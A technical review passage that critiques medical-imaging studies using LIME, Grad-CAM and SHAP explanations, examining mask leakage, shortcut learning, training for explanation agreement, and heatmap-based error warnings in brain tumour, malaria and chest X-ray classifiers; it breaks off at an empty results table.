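BRATS2019 is an earlier edition of the collection that McGonagle and colleagues used for their panels. BR35H is a public set of 3,000 images, half of which show a tumour.

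The BRATS2019 percentages are consistent with a test set of 250 images with a tumour and 250 without. The errors would then have fallen from 14 to 3. A drop that large would rarely happen by chance if the images were independent, but neighbouring slices of one brain look much alike, so the 11 corrected images could come from only two or three patients.

In their abstract, Akgündoğdu and Çelikbaş credit the gain to the integration of the three methods. They don't specify there how they made and merged the masks, whether they also masked the test images, or whether they kept all of a patient's slices on one side of the split. *Brain Tumor Classification Using Convolutional Neural Network and Bitterling Fish Optimization Algorithm* (Ahmed, Yücel and Rahebi, 2026) describes the masks as highlighting tumour areas and augmenting the training data, but doesn't address these three points, each of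 which affects how to interpret the 99.40%.

The merging rule alone can greatly change the size of the masks. Suppose three methods each mark a fifth of the scan, independently of one another. Keeping every pixel that any method marked leaves 49% of the scan. Requiring at least two methods to agree leaves 10%, and requiring all three leaves less than 1%. Real heatmaps overlap more than this, but keeping every marked pixel still includes every method's mistakes, and requiring full agreement may remove most of the tumour.

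### What a mask can give away

If the second network also saw masks at test time, it could have inferred the answer from their shape. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate this with a classifier that must tell whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explanation method marks the object, and the software blanks out the marked pixels. A classifier retrained on these images can then find the answer from the position of the blank area, without seeing the object.

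*Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019) describes an experiment in which this happened. The researchers used images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, with four solid rectangles added to each image, and trained a network to choose which parts to show to a classifier. The network learned to signal the digit through its choice of rectangles and often hid the digit itself. The classifier labeled about 99% of these masked images correctly. When the researchers added random transparent patches to the masks, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits.

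Masks made from tumour heatmaps could reveal the diagnosis in a similar way. *Enhancing brain tumor detection through deep learning and explainable AI techniques* (Hassan, Hathah and colleagues, 2026) measured how spread out Grad-CAM heatmaps were for a different network, using entropy, which is higher for more diffuse maps. The average entropy was 2.91 for scans with a tumour and 7.03 for scans without one, with standard deviations of only 0.50 and 0.64. A second network could probably classify most of these scans by the size or scatter of the mask alone.

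How much this would inflate the accuracy depends on which diagnosis the heatmaps explained. Heatmaps explaining the first network's prediction would reveal that prediction, which was right 97.20% of the time, and the second network could combine it with its own analysis of the scan. If the heatmaps explained the true label, they would reveal the label, and the second network could be almost perfect without having learned anything about tumours. Hospitals could not reproduce that result, because the true label of a new patient's scan is unknown. If the test images had no masks, neither problem arises, and the 99.40% is much better evidence that the second network improved.

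### How good the first network was

Part of the gain on BR35H may simply reflect low accuracy in the first round. Hassan and colleagues list three earlier studies whose networks reached between 99.5% and 99.67% on the same images, and they describe any explanations in those studies as purely qualitative. The first-round accuracy of 96.80% was low by comparison, and the second round raised it to 99.80%, about the level that others reached without such masks. In a test set of 500 images, the difference between 99.67% and 99.80% is less than one image.

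All three studies split the images at random. Hassan and colleagues criticise this because images of one patient can end up in both the training and the test data. One of the networks that reached 99.67% scored only 83.58% on scans from another source. The rise to 99.80% shows that the two-stage procedure can be repeated on a second dataset, but a network trained and tested on BR35H may do badly on scans from other sources.

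### Controls for the second round

To show that the gain comes from combining methods, Akgündoğdu and Çelikbaş would need to run the second round in several other ways, with the same network and amount of training.

| Second round of training | What an equally large gain would suggest |
|---|---|
| The original scans again, without masks | The first network simply needed more training |
| Masks borrowed from other patients' scans | Hiding parts of a scan helps, wherever the masks fall |
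| Masks from LIME, Grad-CAM or SHAP alone | One method is enough |
| Experts' outlines used as masks | The explanations helped by locating the tumour |

The borrowed masks should come from patients with either diagnosis, because the shape of a mask from another tumour scan could still reveal the label. Training is also partly random, so each version should be trained several times. A gain of 2.2 percentage points means little if two runs of the same version differ by one or two points.

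The control that uses only one explanation method matters most for the claim about integration, and it is a realistic alternative. *Attention Deep Feature Extraction from Brain MRIs in Explainable Mode* (Taşcı, 2023) describes a brain tumour classifier that marked the tumour area with Grad-CAM alone.

Expert outlines are available for BRATS2019, and other researchers train on such annotations directly. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) adds a penalty that guides Grad-CAM heatmaps towards the regions that annotators marked. The penalty applies only during training, so the finished classifier needs no outline for a new patient. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, found that the quality of explanations depends on the weight given to such a penalty. If masks from explanations did better than expert outlines, the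 network would be benefiting from something outside the tumour, which could be swelling in the surrounding tissue or a shortcut.

### How retraining can strengthen a shortcut

Expert outlines add knowledge that the first network lacks, whereas explanation masks show only what that network already relies on. If the first network relies mostly on a hospital marker in the corner of the scans and only slightly on the tumour, faithful explanations from LIME, Grad-CAM and SHAP will all highlight the marker.

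A mask that keeps only the highlighted pixels then preserves the marker but removes much of the tumour, and the masked copies are still labelled "tumour". The marker is the best evidence left in these copies, so the second network learns to rely on it more. Requiring the three methods to agree makes this worse, because they may disagree about the tumour's faint signal but all highlight the marker in the corner. Accuracy rises on test scans from the same hospitals, since the marker predicts the label there too. At a hospital without the marker, the second network would probably do worse than the first.

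Masks that hide the highlighted pixels would have the opposite effect. If those pixels show the marker, the second network would have to find other evidence, such as the tumour. But if the first network was already using the tumour, the masks would hide it in scans still labelled "tumour" and push the second network towards a shortcut.

Brain MRI contains such cues even without hospital markers. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work on a widely used collection of 3,064 slices, in which a classifier could predict the tumour type from parts of the image outside the tumour. The cues came from the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slices for each patient.

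### Training for agreement

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, also train a network on explanations, but they make no masks. They reward the network when two explanation methods agree about it. Training normally reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Their loss has a second part:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\big[\mu\, s(E_1,E_2) + (1-\mu)\, p(E_1,E_2)\big].$$

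Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the scores that the two methods give to the features of one example. Their Spearman correlation $s$ compares the ranks of the scores, and their Pearson correlation $p$ compares the scores themselves. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much agreement counts, and $\mu$, usually 0.75, divides the weight between the two correlations. The published formula has a plus sign where this one has a minus sign. That is almost certainly a misprint, because training minimizes $L$ and a plus sign would reward disagreement.

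With $\lambda = 0.5$, a usual loss of 0.30 and a combined correlation of 0.5 give $L = 0.15 - 0.25 = -0.10$. If a change to the network raises the usual loss to 0.50 and the correlation to 0.9, then $L = 0.25 - 0.45 = -0.20$. Training minimizes $L$, so it pushes the network toward this change even though the answers get worse.

The two methods in the loss were plain gradients and integrated gradients. Training requires calculating how each weight affects the explanations, which is easier for gradients than for a method like LIME. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path, while plain gradients use only the end of that path, so the two agree perfectly if the gradient is the same everywhere, as in a linear model. The networks became more linear as $\lambda$ rose, but a standard technique that keeps weights small made networks about as linear and hardly improved agreement, so linearity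 can't fully explain the better agreement.

### Gains in agreement and losses in accuracy

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained small networks on tables of data rather than images. The three tables covered bank marketing, Californian housing and electricity, and each had six or seven features. They measured agreement as the share of feature pairs that two explanation methods ranked in the same order, which is one of the six measures from Krishna and colleagues.

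On the housing data, with $\lambda = 0.5$, agreement between plain and integrated gradients rose from 87% to 96% on new examples. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56% to 79%, although the loss included neither method. Two random rankings agree on half the pairs on average, so the initial 56% was only slightly above chance.

| Accuracy | Linear model | Network, ordinary training | Network, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Network, $\lambda = 0.75$ |
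|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 77.9% |
| Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 79.0% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable because the networks still beat a linear model, which is easy to explain without any of these methods. But on the housing data, training for agreement at $\lambda = 0.5$ removed about half of the network's advantage over the linear model. In a diagnostic classifier, a loss of 1.7 percentage points would mean 17 more errors per 1,000 patients.

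They also checked whether the methods had come to agree on irrelevant features. They doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often a random feature appeared among the five most important. With training for agreement, this happened less often or equally often for all six explanation methods on the bank and electricity data. On the housing data it happened more often for five of the six, and for SHAP the rate rose from 8.7% to 20.4%. They conclude that their loss doesn't corrupt the explanations, which fits the bank and electricity results better than the housing results. Random features also can't substitute for a shortcut in this test, because a shortcut predicts the label, so the network can learn to use it.

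### Why trained agreement is no longer evidence

Agreement between explanation methods is evidence that a classifier is sound only if it is more common for sound classifiers than for unsound ones. Suppose half of all candidate classifiers are sound, meaning they rely on the disease, and the other half rely on a shortcut. After ordinary training, the methods agree for 80% of the sound classifiers and 40% of the unsound ones. A classifier whose methods agree then has a 67% chance of being sound, up from 50%. If training for agreement raises both rates to 95%, that chance falls back to 50%, and the hospital can no longer use agreement to judge whether a classifier is sound.

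The agreement is still real, because the network has changed so that different explanation methods give similar results. This makes the choice of method less arbitrary, the practical benefit that Schwarzschild and colleagues emphasise. They acknowledge that agreement doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable. It also doesn't make the model right, since a linear classifier that used only a hospital marker would produce near-perfect agreement.

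The same problem may affect the two-stage tumour study. Akgündoğdu and Çelikbaş report that their final model did well on fidelity, stability and consistency. If consistency means that LIME, Grad-CAM and SHAP agree about the second network, part of that agreement may come from training the network on data built with those methods' masks. A fairer check would use an explanation method that supplied no masks, or scans with the suspected shortcut removed.

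### Consistency training on medical images

Nobody seems to have trained a medical image classifier for agreement between different explanation methods yet. One obstacle is the amount of computation, since an image 224 pixels wide has about 50,000 pixels to rank, compared with seven features in a table. Training on Grad-CAM heatmaps also requires gradients of gradients because, as *Learning from the Right Regions* explains, Grad-CAM's channel weights are themselves gradients. The researchers avoided this for three transformer networks by treating the weights as constants.

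The closest medical work uses a single explanation method, Grad-CAM. Akter and colleagues tested a training procedure that flips or crops a brain scan and rewards the network if the heatmap flips or crops in the same way. They kept each patient's slices together when splitting the data. The procedure moved the heatmaps closer to the tumours and raised average accuracy from 93.63% to 94.87%, though they don't treat the difference in accuracy as evidence of a better classifier.

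The faithfulness tests gave mixed results. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and the score on a third test, which removes whole superpixels, was 0.57 with and without the procedure. Akter and colleagues didn't measure the consistency that the training was supposed to produce, and they warn that a consistent heatmap may still highlight a shortcut. For tumours of the pituitary gland, the retrained network was right 94% of the time, but the highest point of its heatmap lay inside the tumour in only 13% of scans.

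## Counting supporting methods: a malaria study

Disagreement between explanation methods might also warn doctors about individual diagnoses, without any retraining of the classifier. A doctor would accept the classifier's answer when the methods highlight the same place and look again when they don't. *BrainFusionNet* (2026), which describes a brain tumour classifier, assumes that consistency among LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM is a sign of reliability. Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*. They counted how many of the three methods supported each prediction and compared the counts with the classifier's accuracy.

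The classifier separates two malaria parasites that need different treatment. *Plasmodium falciparum* infection can quickly become severe, while *Plasmodium vivax* infection requires an extra drug to clear parasites that lie dormant in the liver. Bitew and colleagues used 250 public images of thick blood smears, which are films of blood that concentrate the parasites. They cut 2,847 small pictures, called crops, from these images. Of these crops, 1,624 showed falciparum, 489 vivax, 268 white blood cells and 412 background without parasites. They used the remaining 54 to create artificial mixed infections.

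Six networks classified each crop, and the system averaged their probabilities with equal weights. Five of the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and the sixth was a small one trained from scratch. Together they recognised 86% of the falciparum crops and 74% of the vivax crops.

### From heatmaps to votes

Bitew and colleagues made three heatmaps for each crop. They averaged Grad-CAM over the ensemble's pretrained networks, ran LIME with 100 altered copies of the crop, and ran Deep SHAP with 100 training crops as references. They rescaled each heatmap to 0 to 1 and kept the top quarter of its pixels. A method supports the prediction if the IoU of this highlighted area and the box annotators drew around the parasite is at least 0.5.

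| Supporting methods | Crops | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 251 | 73.8% |
| One | 612 | 81.0% |
| Two, any pair | 1,272 | 84.4% |
| Grad-CAM and LIME only | 543 | 86.8% |
| Grad-CAM and SHAP only | 489 | 84.5% |
| LIME and SHAP only | 240 | 78.8% |
| All three | 712 | 89.5% |

Accuracy rises with each additional supporting method. Predictions with at least two supporting methods were right 86.2% of the time, compared with 78.9% for the others.

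The count would be a weak rule for choosing which crops to send to a human. The classifier made about 455 errors, about 182 of them on crops with fewer than two votes. Reviewing all 863 such crops, 30% of the total, would therefore catch 40% of the errors, compared with 30% if the same number were chosen at random. The 712 crops with full support contain about 75 errors, more than the about 66 among the 251 crops with no support.

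### Most of the gap depends on Grad-CAM

Crops supported by LIME and SHAP but not by Grad-CAM did worse (78.8%) than crops supported by a single method (81.0%). With only 240 crops in the first group, the 2.2-point difference could easily be chance. The 8-point difference between this pair and Grad-CAM with LIME is harder to attribute to chance, since their 95% confidence intervals (73.4% to 83.7% and 83.8% to 89.6%) don't overlap. Bitew and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and neighbouring intervals overlap, so they call the order of the pairs descriptive.

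The 78.8% is also almost exactly the accuracy for crops with fewer than two votes, so two votes were associated with higher accuracy only when one came from Grad-CAM. Accuracy was 87.3% when Grad-CAM and at least one other method supported the prediction.

So Grad-CAM alone might do as well as the count. We can't tell from the table, because Bitew and colleagues don't report which method supported each of the 612 single-vote crops. If accuracy on those crops was the same whichever method supported them, a rule based on Grad-CAM alone would produce a gap of 8 to 9 points, slightly more than the two-vote rule's 7.3. The study needed to compare the count with Grad-CAM alone to show that three methods are better than one.

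Even so, the result doesn't show that Grad-CAM is the most reliable method in general. Averaging over several networks may have smoothed its heatmaps, while LIME used only 100 altered copies, a tenth of its default. If a crop has 60 superpixels, LIME has to estimate 61 coefficients from 100 measurements, so some of its missing votes probably reflect sampling noise. Bitew and colleagues acknowledge this but didn't measure how much LIME's heatmaps vary between runs.

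### What the count adds to confidence

The classifier's confidence, meaning its highest predicted probability, already provides a warning signal. Bitew and colleagues found that it separates correct predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.812. Adding the number of supporting methods raised the AUROC to 0.836, a gain of 0.024 (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.041). In 1,000 random pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, the combined score would rank the correct prediction higher in about 24 more pairs than confidence alone.

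The count alone is a poor signal. Its AUROC, calculated from the numbers in the table, is about 0.58, only slightly better than guessing.

A small gain over confidence would still be useful, because few methods achieve one. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, and none of the advanced scores consistently beat the classifier's ordinary probability. Those scores need only the image and the classifier, though, while the malaria count also needs an expert's box.

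### A new patient's image has no box

The warning comes too late if a person has already looked at the image to draw a box around the parasite. A clinic would therefore need another source of boxes. The detection network that locates parasites could supply them, but Bitew and colleagues didn't test the count with its boxes.

The study describes its count as agreement between explanation methods, but the rule never compares the heatmaps with one another. Three identical heatmaps over a staining artefact would agree perfectly and receive no votes. Two heatmaps can each have an IoU of 0.5 with a box that fills a quarter of the crop, yet an IoU of only 0.2 with each other, if they cover different parts of the box and its surroundings. The votes measure plausibility, and the study found that predictions with plausible heatmaps were more often right.

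Bitew and colleagues did measure agreement separately. The mean IoU was 0.63 between Grad-CAM and LIME, 0.57 between Grad-CAM and SHAP, and 0.54 between LIME and SHAP, for an overall mean of 0.58. Since every highlighted area covers a quarter of the crop, an IoU of 0.58 means that two methods share about 73% of their highlighted pixels. Two random selections of that size would have an IoU of about 0.14. Calculating agreement requires no box, so it could be done for a new patient. However, the study reports only average agreement and does not give the accuracy for crops with high and low agreement.

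The table covers all 2,847 crops, including the 412 without a parasite. These should have no parasite box and so no supporting methods, but only 251 crops in the table have none. Bitew and colleagues must have compared the heatmaps of at least 161 parasite-free crops with some other region, and they don't explain which.

### Parasite size can affect both support and accuracy

Every highlighted area has the same size, but the boxes don't. Let $b$ be the share of the crop that the box fills. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two areas, so the highest possible IoU is

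$$\text{IoU}_{\max} = \frac{\min(0.25,\ b)}{\max(0.25,\ b)}.$$

For a box that covers less than 25% of the crop, the highest possible IoU is $b/0.25$, which reaches 0.5 when $b$ is 12.5%. For a larger box it is $0.25/b$, which falls below 0.5 once $b$ exceeds 50%. No method can support the prediction when $b$ is outside the range from 12.5% to 50%, however good its heatmap is. Within that range, an IoU of at least 0.5 requires an overlap of at least $(0.25+b)/3$ of the crop.

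| Share of the crop inside the box | Highest possible IoU | Share of highlighted pixels needed inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | Support impossible |
| 12.5% | 0.50 | 50%, covering the whole box |
| 25% | 1.00 | 67% |
| 40% | 0.63 | 87% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 60% | 0.42 | Support impossible |

How much of a crop the box fills depends on the margin around the parasite, which Bitew and colleagues don't report. With a margin of 10 pixels on every side, boxes 10, 20, and 40 pixels wide fill 11%, 25%, and 44% of their crops. The parasite in the smallest box can't get any votes, and the one in the largest gets a vote only if 93% of the highlighted pixels fall inside its box.

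Size probably affects accuracy as well. A parasite 10 pixels wide contains little detail, and enlarging its crop to the networks' 224-pixel input size adds none. Large parasites are more often vivax, which the classifier recognised less often than falciparum. Vivax parasites averaged 0.114 of a white blood cell's area, compared with 0.072 for falciparum. Very small and very large parasites could therefore have fewer votes and more errors for reasons unrelated to the explanations.

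Two results limit how much size can explain. The gap was 6.2 points among falciparum crops and 8.4 among vivax crops, so it doesn't come only from mixing an easy species with a hard one. Grad-CAM's mean IoU with the boxes was 0.76, and a crop can reach that value only if its box fills between 19% and 33% of its area. Most boxes therefore probably filled about a quarter of the crop, the size at which votes are easiest to get.

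Bitew and colleagues also compared this 0.76 with two baselines, 0.41 for a heatmap that always marks the centre and 0.25 for a random one. The random baseline is puzzling because a random quarter of the pixels would have an expected IoU of about 0.14 with a box of the same size, and would reach 0.25 only if the box filled the entire crop. The random heatmaps may have used a different threshold rule.

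The centre baseline could be used to test the size explanation directly. Its patch sits in the middle of every crop regardless of the classifier, so whether it "supports" a prediction depends only on the size and position of the box. If the classifier were also more accurate on crops supported by this patch, box size and position would explain at least part of the gap. The study reports the patch's mean IoU but not the classifier's accuracy on the crops it would support.

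Changing the settings is a less direct check. Bitew and colleagues varied the required IoU from 0.30 to 0.60 and the highlighted share from 10% to 30% of the pixels, and the gap stayed between 5.6 and 8.9 points. These changes also shift which box sizes can receive votes. When 10% of the pixels are highlighted and the required IoU is 0.5, a box has to fill between 5% and 20% of the crop to receive a vote.

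### Training images in the table

The ensemble was trained on 1,708 of the 2,847 crops in the table and tuned on another 456, which together make up 76% of the total. Networks often do better on images they were trained on, and their heatmaps may also fit the parasites better in those images. This could create a link between support and accuracy that doesn't exist for new images.

For this reason, the result on the 683 crops from 60 held-out images matters more. Bitew and colleagues report the same gap there, 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 11.8. They calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling whole images, since crops from one smear tend to resemble each other.

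That interval is narrower than 683 crops should allow. For independent crops, the interval extends on each side of the gap by roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the accuracies of the supported and unsupported crops, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are their numbers. If the held-out crops divide in the same proportion as the full set, $n_1$ is 476 and $n_2$ is 207, which gives 6.4 points. The similarity between crops from the same image, as measured in the study, increases this to about 7.6. The interval should then run from about 0 to 15, whereas the published one extends about 4.5 points on each side.

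The figures for each species have the same problem. The vivax interval, 2.1 to 14.8, is the same for all crops and for the held-out images. The held-out images contain only 117 vivax crops, too few for an interval much narrower than 16 points on each side. The falciparum interval is also the same in both analyses. The most likely explanation is that the supposedly held-out analysis used all the crops. If so, the study has no estimate of the gap on new images.

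The 60 test images must also have been used to train or validate the detection network, because its 200 training images and 50 validation images make up the whole set of 250.

### The planned validation

Bitew and colleagues present the work as a pilot study that must not inform clinical decisions. They used one public dataset and no images from an outside source. They call their thresholds heuristic and acknowledge that the IoU depends on the size of the box because the highlighted area is fixed. They also note that confidence might explain part of the link between votes and accuracy, and that a box around a parasite doesn't capture everything an expert uses to identify the species.

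The planned study would use 2,739 images from Rwanda, with labels corrected by PCR, a genetic test that can identify the species. It would also test the system on falciparum in datasets from Ghana and Nigeria, and on vivax in a South Asian collection. Parasitologists would assess 10% of the heatmaps. The team intends to set its hypotheses, thresholds and analyses before seeing the data, which would remove much of the doubt about the cut-offs.

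This would be a much stronger test of the vote count. But the plan doesn't mention comparing accuracy when the heatmaps agree closely with each other and when they don't, so it might not show whether a warning can work without a box.

### Maps of agreement and disagreement

In *Beyond Accuracy*, another malaria study, Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) compared heatmaps without using annotations. They trained four networks to recognise infected cells in thin blood smears, where the cells lie in a single layer. The networks reached about 96% accuracy. For the three convolutional networks, the researchers compared Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, a related method that weights each channel by the classifier's score when only the areas active in that channel are visible. They also compared integrated gradients with a gradient-based version of SHAP.

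For two heatmaps $S_A$ and $S_B$, both stretched to the range from 0 to 1, they calculate the difference at each pixel, $D = |S_A - S_B|$. The disagreement map marks the pixels where

$$D > \mu_D + k\,\sigma_D,$$

with $\mu_D$ and $\sigma_D$ the mean and standard deviation of $D$ over the image. The agreement map marks the pixels where both heatmaps are high by their own standards:

$$S_A > \mu_A + k\,\sigma_A \quad\text{and}\quad S_B > \mu_B + k\,\sigma_B.$$

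They used $k = 1$ in the main analysis and also tried 0.5 and 2. Unlike an average, the agreement map always leaves out pixels that only one method scored highly.

The disagreement map shows where two methods differ most, but its area doesn't show how much they differ. If every difference in the image became ten times smaller, the mean and standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and the map would mark the same pixels. Two nearly identical heatmaps can therefore produce as large a disagreement map as two very different ones. A warning system would also need a measure of how much the methods differ, such as the mean of $D$ or an IoU.

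In the examples, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM differed in connected patches, which lay near the parasite's outer edge on EfficientNet-B0 and inside the parasite on ResNet-18. Integrated gradients and SHAP differed in scattered pixels that looked like noise. This version of SHAP averages the integrated gradients calculation over many reference images, so changing the reference images was enough to produce visible disagreement.

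Kanamugire and Djoumessi didn't report testing these maps against diagnostic errors. They write that the patterns of disagreement arise whether or not the prediction is correct, which would make disagreement a poor warning of errors, but they give no figures for this. Their insertion and deletion tests can't be used to check it because they included only images that all the networks classified correctly. They recommend using low confidence and poor image quality, rather than heatmaps, to trigger human review.

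Bitew and colleagues also tried a box-free rule for detecting infections with both species. It flags a crop as mixed if the probabilities for falciparum and vivax differ by less than 0.12 and the two species' heatmaps have an IoU of at least 0.40. Of 44 artificial images blending the two parasites, the full system recognised 27, and a version without the heatmap condition recognised 4. But a crop has to meet both conditions, so removing one shouldn't reduce the number flagged. The two versions must have differed in some other way, so the improvement can't be attributed to the heatmaps.

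### Agreement as a warning in other studies

In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) propose showing doctors an agreement score next to the classifier's confidence. Their prototype could respond to low agreement with a warning or a prompt to reconsider. They compared Grad-CAM with integrated gradients on 40 skin images, counting an IoU of 0.5 or more as high agreement and 0.4 or less as low.

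The mean IoU was 0.13, with a variance of 0.01. Very few of the 40 images can have reached 0.4 with those figures, so the warning would appear for almost every patient. Hagiwara and colleagues illustrate the warning with a harmless mole that the classifier confidently classifies as a melanoma. They describe this image's agreement score of 0.363 as relatively low. If that score is the same IoU, it is nearly three times the mean, so the explanation methods agreed more on this misclassified image than on a typical one.

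The researchers inspected the low-agreement images by hand and found that many had ambiguous or complex patterns, but they don't report accuracy at different levels of agreement. They acknowledge that several methods can agree on the same faulty behaviour and that disagreement doesn't mean a diagnosis is wrong.

Low agreement is common in other studies too. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) compared the most important pixels in LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM heatmaps of chest X-rays and consistently found little overlap. In *Investigating discrepancies in accuracy, agreement and interpretability for single-frame embryo classification tasks*, the IoU of Grad-CAM and LIME was about 0.25 for one network and 0.27 for another. The malaria study's higher value of 0.58 may partly reflect its tight crops, in which a parasite takes up much of the image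 and leaves little else to highlight.

Different networks can also reach the same diagnosis but have different heatmaps. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared three networks on lung cancer scans. Their predictions agreed almost perfectly (above 0.99), but the agreement between their LIME heatmaps was below 0.26. A warning based on differences between networks' heatmaps would probably flag many correct diagnoses.

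*Enhancing Confidence and Interpretability of a CNN-Based Wafer Defect Classification Model*, a study of semiconductor wafers, directly compares the agreement between Grad-CAM and LIME for correct and wrong predictions. Their IoU was 0.528 for correct classifications and 0.319 for wrong ones, and the correlation between their scores was 0.349 for correct classifications and 0.002 for wrong ones. Supporters of agreement would expect this pattern, but the study describes the first group as correct classifications with high consensus scores, which it calculates from the same IoU and correlation. If it selected the images by their consensus scores, the higher agreement follows from the selection.

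Such comparisons are hard to find for medical images. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) measured how strongly a heatmap concentrates on the chest, a related signal that doesn't require an expert to draw a box. This signal did not identify errors at new hospitals.

The malaria data could be used to test directly whether agreement between heatmaps predicts accuracy. Researchers could group the held-out crops by the IoU between their heatmaps and compare accuracy across the groups, taking confidence and parasite size into account. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 7.3-point gap, they would need about 1,500 crops from some 130 images, before adjusting for confidence or size. The 60 held-out images are too few, but training the ensemble several times and holding out a different group of images each time would make all 250 usable. Bitew and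 colleagues provide their code as a notebook that runs in about 40 minutes on a free graphics processor, so several rounds of training would take little time or money.

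## Explanations as error warnings at new hospitals: a chest X-ray study

Warnings about wrong diagnoses matter most when a classifier is used at a hospital that didn't supply its training images, because it often makes more mistakes there. The warnings also have to work without an expert's box. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested whether heatmaps can provide such warnings for chest X-rays, and compared the heatmaps with the classifier's own confidence.

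### Two networks and three sites

Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks, DenseNet-121 (a convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer), on a public collection of X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. Both networks score 14 findings separately, such as pneumonia or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and flag a finding when its score exceeds a threshold. The team set the thresholds on NIH images and used the same thresholds at the other sites.

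| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test X-rays | 21,834 | 720 | 3,000 |
| Source of labels | Radiology reports | Consensus of three or five radiologists | Consensus of five radiologists |
| Decisions per network | 262,008 | 5,760 | 36,000 |
| Flags, DenseNet-121 | 19,862 | 480 | 1,160 |
| Correct flags, DenseNet-121 | 35.8% | 52.9% | 43.4% |
| Flags, ViT-B/16 | 20,214 | 679 | 1,502 |
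| Correct flags, ViT-B/16 | 34.3% | 51.4% | 37.0% |

Each pairing of an X-ray with a finding counts as one decision, which gives 303,768 decisions per network. About 86% come from the training hospital, so the evidence about wrong flags at new hospitals is limited to 1,640 flags for DenseNet-121 and 2,181 for ViT-B/16.

The networks still ranked patients well at the new sites. On the findings that both sites label, DenseNet-121's average AUROC fell only from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford, and on the findings shared with Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893. The thresholds transferred much worse. DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only one of 121 cases (0.8%) at Stanford.

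### Anatomical enrichment

To turn a heatmap into a number, Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly it concentrates on the chest. They call this anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heatmap's total score inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}.$$

Suppose the chest covers half of an X-ray and contains 80% of the heatmap's total score. Then $E$ is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. If another hospital frames its X-rays more tightly, so that the chest covers 80% of the image, a heatmap with 80% of its score in the chest has an $E$ of 1, the same as a heatmap spread evenly over the whole image. Without dividing by the chest's share of the image, the two hospitals' heatmaps would look equally concentrated.

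A separate network outlines the lungs and heart, so doctors don't have to draw anything. The chest region consists of these outlined areas, the space between them and a small margin. It contained 96% to 99% of the average area that radiologists had marked as abnormal, depending on the site.

Enrichment is only a coarse measure of plausibility. It could expose a classifier that relies on a hospital marker in the corner of the image, but a heatmap over the healthy left lung can score as well as one over the diseased right lung. A finer check would need an expert's outline. On 520 findings at Stanford that radiologists had also located, the highest point of DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 38.1% for ViT-B/16 and 88.8% for the radiologists.

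### Three hypotheses fixed in advance

Chapagai and colleagues wrote down three hypotheses before the analysis:

1. Heatmaps for the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
2. Correct flags have higher enrichment than wrong ones.
3. Adding enrichment to the classifier's confidence improves error detection at a new hospital.

The third is the one that matters to a hospital choosing a warning system, since enrichment is worth calculating only if it adds something to confidence. The team used two measures of confidence. The margin $m$ is the distance between the finding's score and its threshold, and $g$ is how much the predicted probability changes when software mirrors the X-ray. They then fitted a formula for the chance that a decision is correct:

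$$s = \sigma(\gamma_0 + \gamma_1 m + \gamma_2 g + \gamma_3 E).$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, and the $\gamma$ values are weights learned from data. A second formula leaves out the term with $E$. The team fitted both formulas on half of the NIH test patients, then applied them unchanged to the other half and to the two new sites. A hospital would use a warning system supplied with the classifier in much the same way. The team compared the formulas by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one.

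The first hypothesis held for DenseNet-121 in like-for-like comparisons. Heatmaps were less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. For cardiomegaly, the median enrichment fell from 1.94 at NIH to 1.71 at Stanford. ViT-B/16's heatmaps changed in both directions. Heatmaps can therefore show that the images differ in some way, but finding wrong diagnoses is a separate task. Bernhardt and colleagues caution that a score's ability to recognise unfamiliar images does not reliably predict its ability to detect errors.

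### What enrichment added to confidence

The table shows the AUROC for separating correct from wrong flags. The last column compares the two fitted formulas.

| Network and site | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
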